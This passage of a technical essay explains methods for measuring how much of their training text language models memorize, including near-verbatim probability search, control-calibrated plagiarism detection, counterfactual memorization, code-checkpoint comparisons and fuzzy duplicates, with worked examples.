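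This procedure doesn't give a false-positive rate, because neighboring windows share most of their text and each cutoff comes from one book's highest score. Another unseen book might contain a more predictable passage. But the results don't depend much on the exact cutoff, since 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passes a cutoff 100,000 times higher.

The percentages may include some text that the model has not memorized, because every token in a window counts if the window passes. If a model gives 30 tokens in a 50-token window a probability near 1 and the other 20 a typical probability of 10%, the product is about 10⁻²⁰. The window passes, so all 50 tokens count, even though the model is unlikely to write 20 of them.

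Much less of the text would appear in practice. A passage needs a probability of at least 0.003% to have a 95% chance of being generated within 100,000 attempts. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this condition, compared with the 68.5% above the cutoff. The matched comparison thus gives evidence that the model stores more than half the book in a form that random sampling would almost never reproduce, even if the user prompts the model with exact text from the book.

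The 12.3% figure depends on the method as well as the number of attempts. A search that keeps the most probable partial continuations recovered 10.4% of the book exactly, using about as much compute as 20 random samples per passage. This included 1.8% of the book that was too improbable to appear in 100,000 samples.

### Allowing a few edits

To include near-copies, the near-verbatim study by Cooper and colleagues adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a fixed edit distance of the true suffix. The edit distance is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For a prefix p, a suffix s and a limit of ε edits,

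near-verbatim probability = Σ Pr(v | p), summed over all continuations v of the same length as s within ε edits of s

For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model gives the exact suffix a probability of 14.3% and two slightly different versions 14.8% and 6.7%. All the versions the study found within five edits, including the exact one, total 71.6%. Greedy decoding produces the 14.8% version, so an exact-match test would not count this passage as memorized, although the model writes an exact or near-exact copy in at least seven of ten sampled attempts.

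Calculating the full sum is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token suffix by at most two replacements. Estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably by random sampling would take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search instead:

1. Extend each partial continuation with its 40 most probable next tokens.
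2. Keep the 20 most probable results and repeat.
3. At the last token, keep all 800 results and add up the probabilities of those within the edit limit.

The sum may be too low but never too high, because it leaves out continuations the search discarded. The search works well for memorized text because a 50-token passage with a probability above 0.1% must consist almost entirely of highly ranked tokens. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 random samples.

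They tested Olmo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, with a limit of five edits:

| Measure | Exact copies | Within five edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1%, by beam search | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The gain from allowing edits is slightly smaller than the second row suggests, because the search misses some exact copies. Calculating the probabilities of exact copies directly gives 1.61% instead of 1.42%.

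Llama 2 70B could reproduce 1,606 more of the 13,390 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* when five edits were allowed. For 1,289 of these, the exact suffix had zero probability under top-k sampling. The differences were mostly in spelling, punctuation and minor syntax, such as an added space after a dash. The model may have trained on several editions of the novel, so some of these near-copies could be exact copies of another edition.

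For *The Da Vinci Code*, the share a user could generate within 100,000 attempts rises from 12.3% to 18.7% when near-copies count as well as exact ones. But the share above the cutoff falls from 68.5% to 51.5%, because the search finds only part of the probability of very unlikely passages. The fall can't mean that the model has memorized less, since every exact copy is also a near-copy.

Edit distance does not solve the problem of paraphrase. The ferry report's suffix has 27 words, and turning it into the rewording that keeps Captain Adeyemi and Gull Rock takes about 17 word edits. A limit of five edits excludes this rewording, but a limit of 17 would also admit texts that share little more than common words and sentence structure. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers use simple distances and low limits partly because looser similarity measures tend to mix memorization with generalization.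 A plagiarism detector accepts much looser matches than an exact-match test does, so it needs controls even more.

### Calibrating the search and the detector

Cooper and colleagues do not apply their method to plagiarism detectors, but it works with any fixed procedure for prompting a model and scoring its output. For a fine-tuned model, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, set aside 10,000 randomly chosen texts as controls and remove those that duplicate training text.
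2. After fine-tuning, split the controls and 10,000 training texts into prefixes and suffixes in the same way.
3. Prompt the model with both sets of prefixes, using the same decoding method.
4. Run the search and the detector on both sets of continuations with identical settings.
5. Subtract the flagged rate for the controls from the flagged rate for the training texts.

The control rate measures different things depending on which index the control continuations are searched against. One option is an index of the 10,000 control suffixes. The model never trained on these, so a match means it produced something like the right ending without having seen it. This rate measures how predictable the suffixes are, including when a suffix repeats facts from its prefix.

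The other option is to search only the training suffixes. The index then doesn't contain the true endings of the control texts, so the rate measures how often a continuation resembles some other text by chance. The rate excludes matches that occur because a text's prefix and suffix share facts, which may be the largest source of false alarms in news data.

Suppose the control text is a new ferry report that begins "The ferry Isolde left Port Ellery with sixty passengers" and later mentions the sixty passengers again. If the model repeats that number, its continuation may match the control's suffix, even though the training index contains no such text. If the model instead writes that Ruth Adeyemi anchored off Gull Rock, its continuation matches the training report about the *Marguerite* but not the control's suffix.

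The second match is real memorization, because the model reproduced a training text, even though the prompt was unseen. A search of the training suffixes can therefore find memorization with control prompts too, and subtracting the control match rate could remove some of the memorization the experiment is supposed to measure.

| Index for the control continuations | Main causes of a match | Problem with subtracting the rate |
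| --- | --- | --- |
| Control suffixes | Predictable endings, facts from the prompt, stock phrases | Overstates false alarms if duplicates of training text remain |
| Training suffixes | Stock phrases, common subjects, real reproduction of another training text | Omits matches with a text's own suffix and may count real memorization as error |

The control suffixes are better for the subtraction because, as in the main experiment, the search covers the continuation's own suffix and 9,999 others. The two indexes should be the same size, since a larger one is likely to contain closer chance matches. The training-only search is still useful as a separate check on how much of the flagged text is material that appears across the data set.

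If the detector flagged 22% of the training continuations and 15% of the control continuations, the calibrated rate would be 7 percentage points. With 10,000 texts in each group, random sampling would give a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 8 points. If the search and the detector together caught 70% of real cases, correcting for detector errors would give a true rate of about 13%.

The experimenter should also calculate the difference separately for each type of match. Low-confidence paraphrase matches, for example, would add no evidence of memorization if they were just as common among controls, but if they were much rarer there, discarding them would lose useful evidence.

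Running both groups through the model before fine-tuning adds another check. Because the texts were split at random, both groups are equally likely to have appeared in the model's earlier training, so their flagged rates should be nearly equal. After fine-tuning, a change in the model's writing style should affect both rates, while memorization should raise only the rate for the group used in fine-tuning.

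A flagged rate is still weak evidence about any single continuation. If the detector flags 15% of the controls, each flagged training continuation has a p-value of about 15%, too high for a claim at the 5% level. A stricter test could score each continuation by the length of the longest passage the detector matches in any of the ten candidates, or zero if there is no match. With 9,999 controls and a false-positive rate of 5%, the cutoff would be the 500th-longest control match. If that match were 140 characters long, a training continuation would need a match of more than 140 characters to count as memorized.

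Setting the minimum match length with controls based on text the model has never seen would replace the arbitrary minimums of 50 and 150 characters with one suited to the model and the type of text. It would also account for the extra false positives from comparing each continuation with ten candidates, because the controls go through the same ten comparisons. A score that gives more weight to rare words, such as names, might detect more memorization than length does at the same false-positive rate.

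Removing duplicates is harder for paraphrases than for exact copies. If two newspapers report the same accident and only one report is in the training data, a test that counts rewordings can't treat the other as unseen. One solution is to put all reports of an event on the same side of the random split. Using the detector to remove every control that resembles a training text would be riskier, because it would also remove texts that are merely predictable. The control rate would then be too low, unless the experimenter applied the same filter to the training texts.

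A similar comparison is possible for freely generated text, which has no prefixes to match. Lee and colleagues could have searched for their COVID-19 model's output in the 200,000 papers it trained on and in 200,000 similar papers it had not seen. The textbook sentence about natural killer cells would probably have matched text in both collections, whereas a passage memorized from one paper should match only the training collection.

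## Comparing models trained with and without a text

A control text can differ from a training text in subject, date or difficulty, and such differences can look like memorization. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same text on two groups of models, one trained on data that includes it and one trained on data that doesn't. A predictable sentence is easy for both groups, so predictability alone can't produce a difference between them.

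### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a measure based on this comparison. For a training text x,

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x ∉ S′]

S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, A(S) is the model that the training procedure A produces from S, and M measures how well a model performs on x. E is the average over random subsets and other randomness in training. For M they used accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's most probable next token is correct, given the true text up to that position.

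For example, suppose eight small models each train on a random half of a newspaper's reports. Each of the two texts below is in four of the halves:

| Text | Accuracy of models trained with it | Accuracy of models trained without it | Memorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferry report | 88%, 84%, 81%, 87% | 46%, 41%, 49%, 44% | 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 |
| One printing of a weekly subscription notice | 97%, 96%, 98%, 97% | 96%, 95%, 96%, 97% | 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01 |

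Models trained without the notice also reproduce its wording, which shows that the wording is available from other printings. If we looked only at the models trained with the notice, it would seem more thoroughly memorized than the ferry report.

When models are trained on random subsets of the data, every model contributes to the score of every text, because it was trained on some texts and not on the rest. Comparing two models that differ by a single text would be simpler, but chance differences between training runs would be much larger than the effect of that text, and each text would need a new pair of models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three data sets (news, general web pages and Wikipedia). Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so for each text, roughly 100 models were trained with it and 300 without it.

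In the news data, unusual text scored highest, such as a press release in capital letters (0.65). Reports of specific events often scored in the middle, such as an article about a suspended Texas student (0.28). Automated notices about stock options, which differ only in company names and numbers, scored about 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly. A low score can therefore mean either that models can predict a text without training on it or that they failed to learn it from training.

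Repetition lowers the score, whereas it raises the chance that a model will reproduce a text. Among about 38,000 news texts with near-duplicates, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. A simple model explains why. Suppose one copy of x is enough to raise accuracy from b to a, and the data contain d other copies. A model trained on a random quarter without x misses all the others with probability 0.75ᵈ, so

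mem(x) = 0.75ᵈ × (a − b)

The ferry report's counterfactual memorization of 0.40 would fall to 0.30 with one other copy, 0.09 with five and 0.02 with ten. With ten, nearly every model could reproduce the report, even though the score would be close to zero. The score measures how much a model's performance depends on one document, which can differ greatly from how much of the text the model stores.

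The main obstacle is the cost of training the models. Zhang and colleagues found that rankings of texts became stable only with about 100 models or more. They trained models with 112 million weights for 60 passes through small data sets, far more passes than is usual for large models. Training even two versions of a model with 32 billion weights on trillions of tokens is too expensive for most researchers, so they look for an existing model to use in place of the one trained without the text.

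### A reference model for code

Developers sometimes publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B. The reference model had finished general pretraining, and the target model had also gone through a later phase on selected data. For each of 5,000 Python functions from one data set used in that phase, they gave both models the line that names the function and its inputs, along with up to 250 tokens of preceding code.

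The target model completed 1.6% of the functions nearly verbatim, with a BLEU score of at least 0.75, compared with 1.2% for the reference model. The reference model may have managed this because it saw similar code in pretraining or because the functions are predictable. Meeus and colleagues counted 0.5% of the functions as counterfactually memorized, meaning that only the target model's completion reached the threshold.

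The 0.5% is slightly more than the difference between the two rates. The target model completed about 80 functions and the reference model about 60. Of those 80, 25 were new, so about 55 were completed by both models and about five by the reference model alone (anywhere from zero to about twelve, given the rounding in the published percentages). Further training can evidently push a completion below the threshold for reasons unrelated to memorization, so it can presumably push some above it too. The net gain of 0.4 points allows for such changes by subtracting the functions that only the reference model completed, which the 0.5% doesn't do.

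A program can do the same thing as another program without sharing much of its text. Meeus and colleagues therefore tested whether the completed functions behaved like the originals:

1. An AI coding agent sets up an environment in which the original function can run, with stand-ins for missing software.
2. The agent writes ten inputs that together exercise at least 80% of the function's lines.
3. It runs the original and both models' versions on each input, then compares results, error messages and side effects such as written files.
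4. A version counts as equivalent if it behaves identically on at least 80% of the inputs.

A function is counterfactually functionally memorized if the target model's version is equivalent, its BLEU score is below 0.75, and the reference model's version is not equivalent. Olmo 3 32B memorized 1.0% to 3.4% of functions in this sense, depending on the data set. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model wrote a differently structured function, with a BLEU score of 0.26, that matched the original on 80% of inputs, while the reference model's version matched it on none.

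For code, text similarity and the execution test cannot replace each other. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that text similarity flagged failed the execution test, meaning they behaved differently from the original.

The later training phase contained much more than the 5,000 test functions, and it may have made the target model better at programming. Some equivalent functions could come from that improvement, just as fine-tuning on news could raise false alarms by improving a model's news style. Meeus and colleagues reduced this risk by withholding written descriptions of the functions and selecting ones with distinctive logic, such as fixed business rules, since general programming skill would not supply details like arbitrary values for a list of cities.

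The factual content of prose can be compared in a similar way, even though prose can't be executed. For the ferry report, an experimenter could write questions whose answers aren't in the prefix: how far out the engine failed, who the captain was, where the ferry anchored and when the tug arrived. A continuation that contains the same four answers as the report, in any wording, would be functionally similar to it. If the continuation from a model trained without the report has a different captain and anchorage, memorization is by far the best explanation for the first model's match.

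Such a test could catch rewordings that share too few words for the plagiarism detector to find. The code results suggest that some likely exist, but the 92.2% figure doesn't necessarily apply to prose, because programmers can rename every variable without changing what a function does, while someone rewording a news story has to keep its names and numbers.

Language models could answer the questions or judge the pairs directly. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best judge found 68% of the equivalent Python functions, while measures of text similarity found 26% to 29%. But only 1.97% of the functions were equivalent, so only about 58% of the judge's positive verdicts would be correct.

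### Near-copies left in the training data

Removing a document from the training data doesn't necessarily remove its content. Other documents may quote it, reprint it with a new headline or fill in the same template. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much these near-copies, or "fuzzy duplicates", contribute to memorization.

In one experiment, researchers generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin for each one to decide whether to insert it, along with several altered copies, into a model's training data. After training, they used the model's token probabilities to guess which passages were in its training data. They scored the guesses by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage ranks above a randomly chosen omitted one, so 0.5 is chance.

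*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported an AUC of 0.59 when a passage appeared once in the training data and 0.90 when it appeared ten times. With one exact copy and nine copies that each had 4 tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.87. Replacing 32 tokens in each of the nine lowered it to 0.68, still above the result for a single copy.

The 2026 study converts these scores into an exact-duplicate equivalent, ρ. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact copies, ρ is 0.6.

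| Change to each copy | Exact-duplicate equivalent ρ |
| --- | --- |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered through the training data | 0.48 |

The replacement figures come from several models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and the others come from GPT-Neo 1.3B alone. The last row is the biggest problem for comparing models trained with and without a text, because scattered quotations can have almost half the effect of exact copies even if no document contains the whole passage.

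Near-copies are common in real training data. In SlimPajama, a web collection whose developers had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies with about 10% of their tokens changed. If each near-copy counts for 0.6 of an exact copy, deleting the exact copies would still leave the equivalent of 1,800 exact copies. This estimate is rough because each additional copy probably has less effect at such high numbers.

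Shared meaning mattered much less for memorization than shared tokens. Replacing words with plausible alternatives preserved only slightly more memorization than replacing them with random words, and paraphrases contributed mainly through the words they shared with the original. The code study's results seem to conflict with this, because Python functions that Olmo 3 32B reproduced in different wording had 83 near-duplicates in meaning on average, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

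The two results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model had learned one exact passage, and a model doesn't learn exact wording from reworded copies. Meeus and colleagues tested whether a model could produce the same logic in any form, which it might well learn from many differently written versions. A paraphrase match is closer to the second outcome, so near-duplicates in meaning could matter more for it than one would expect from the figures for exact passages.

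### The dispute over completing removed text

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, ran a removal experiment at a scale few others have attempted. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. Under greedy decoding, the model produced the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 sequences.

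They deleted every exact copy of those sequences and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences, or roughly 60,000. In the strictest version of the experiment, they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared any five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The model trained on the remaining data completed about 1% of them.

The sequences that survived exact removal include a standard definition of dyslexia, a form-letter introduction to a family's history and a web page giving the phase of the moon on a date in 2051. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one in the original training data. Under the strictest filter, more of the surviving sequences were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no cases of what they call creative generalization,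 in which a model produces a text that neither similar documents nor an obvious pattern could explain.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues built training data from which models could learn a text, even though the data contained no long stretch of it. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy at random. A model with only 0.5 billion weights learned to complete one of the texts from such copies, because the tokens missing from one copy were present in others. They conclude that counting shared word sequences is an inadequate way to decide whether a text was in the training data.

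Cooper and colleagues object that the training data could still contain near-duplicates of the sequences the experiment treated as absent. They count a text as part of the training data if the data contain something sufficiently close to it, so completing that text can be ordinary memorization. They call it "too strong" to conclude that reproducing a text is unreliable evidence of memorization. They also argue that such evidence depends on the prompts, the decoding method and the baseline, so the failure of one test doesn't discredit another that uses matched controls.

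The objection is convincing for the 40%, and Liu and colleagues' own search supports it. The result does not show that models invent long passages that happen to match real documents. The strict filter removes most near-duplicates, so the 1% needs a different explanation. One is predictability, since a counting sequence is easy to continue and the suffixes were only 25 tokens long. Matched controls would presumably be easy to continue too, so a calibrated test would not support any claim about such sequences.

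Much of the disagreement is about what "trained on" means. Cooper and colleagues let the researcher choose how much two texts can differ and still count as a match, and no obvious limit works for every case. Suppose the training data contains a 50-token passage only as altered copies, each with half its tokens replaced. Each copy is about 25 edits from the original. The five-edit limit in their near-verbatim study would classify the passage as absent, although the copies together contain all of it. A limit of 25 would match many unrelated texts.

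The 40% figure is also a poor estimate for ordinary documents, because the first model had already memorized every sequence in the experiment. Such sequences tend to be repetitive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-removal experiment with Olmo 2 1B and 1,000 sequences, and found that many of the memorized openings were software licenses and other boilerplate. A model trained without a private letter that had no near-copies would be much less likely to reproduce it.

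Choosing a filter involves a trade-off. Exact removal deleted only 0.05% of the training tokens, but it left so much similar text that the comparison missed much of the memorization. The strictest filter deleted about 31% of the tokens, far more than the target sequences, so a change in the model's output could have other causes.

### Finding the source of a match

A paraphrase match can arise from one training document, from several documents about the same event, or from general knowledge. The search engine returns the most similar documents in all three cases. If a news agency's report appeared in 30 newspapers, small differences in wording or length decide which copy ranks first, so the ranking doesn't show which copy affected the model.

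Retraining could distinguish the three cases:

| Origin of the match | After removing only the retrieved text | After removing every text about the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The retrieved text alone | The match disappears | The match disappears |
| Several texts about the event | The match usually remains | The match disappears |
| General knowledge or the prompt | The match remains | The match remains |

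A text may be a source of a match even if a model trained without it still produces the match. If two newspapers printed the same ferry report and either copy was enough for the model to learn it, the model would still reproduce the report after one copy was removed. Testing each copy this way would suggest that neither had an effect, even though the original model had learned the report from both.

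Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of one training text on another text with counterfactual influence:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x ∉ S]

Here x is the possible source and x′ is the text whose origin is in question. They calculated this for news articles that they had kept out of training. The table compares each article's influence score with the memorization score of the training text, which is the influence of that text on itself:

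| Relation between the two texts | Influence | Memorization of the training text | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same article at two web addresses | 0.378 | 0.378 | 100% |
| Almost identical reports about Pope Benedict XVI | 0.121 | 0.165 | 73% |
| Two versions of a hockey report with slightly different wording | 0.067 | 0.144 | 47% |
| Two different reports of a turkey recall | 0.036 | 0.209 | 17% |

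These are only four examples, but they show why influence is hard to use for paraphrases. The two recall reports describe the same event, yet their score is not far above 0.02, the level below which Zhang and colleagues saw no relation between texts. This is partly because M depends on predicting the exact next tokens, so it may increase little when a model learns a fact in other words. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying successive versions of Wikipedia articles to measure how much a text influences a paraphrase of itself.

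They also looked for sources of 24,576 texts generated by Grover, a news-writing model with 1.5 billion weights. The strongest influences on these texts were about half as large as those on real articles. This is weak evidence about Grover's memorization, because the calculation covered only part of its training data and used separate, much smaller models.

Researchers can sometimes identify a single source without retraining. If only one document in the complete training data puts Ruth Adeyemi at Gull Rock, and a model's continuation also puts her there, those details very probably came from that document. A shared error is even better evidence. If only one newspaper misspelled the captain's name and the model repeats the misspelling, the other reports are unlikely sources. Both arguments require searching all the training data, including the base model's, and neither works for a textbook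 fact like the one about natural killer cells.

The full comparison is feasible for a small fine-tuned model. An experimenter could fine-tune 20 models, each on a random half of the texts, with every text in exactly ten of the halves. For each text, all 20 models would receive the same prefix, and the detector would compare their continuations with that text's suffix. M would be 1 if the detector found a match and 0 otherwise. The average difference in M between models trained with and without a text would measure how much training on it raises the flagged rate. Matches caused by facts copied from the prefix would largely cancel out, because every model receives the same prefix.

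Putting all reports of an event in the same half of the training data would show whether a match depends on the model having seen any coverage of the event. If splitting by event produces a large difference between the models but splitting by report produces a small one, the models probably learned the story from several reports.

The average result over thousands of texts would be more reliable than the result for any one text. Suppose the detector flags a text for nine of the ten models trained with it and one of the ten trained without it. If training on the text had no effect, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about once in 1,800 cases. Among 10,000 texts that the detector flags for half of the models, five or six would show such a split by chance. A perfect split, in which the detector flags the text for all ten models trained with it and none of the others,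 would occur by chance only once in about 185,000 cases.
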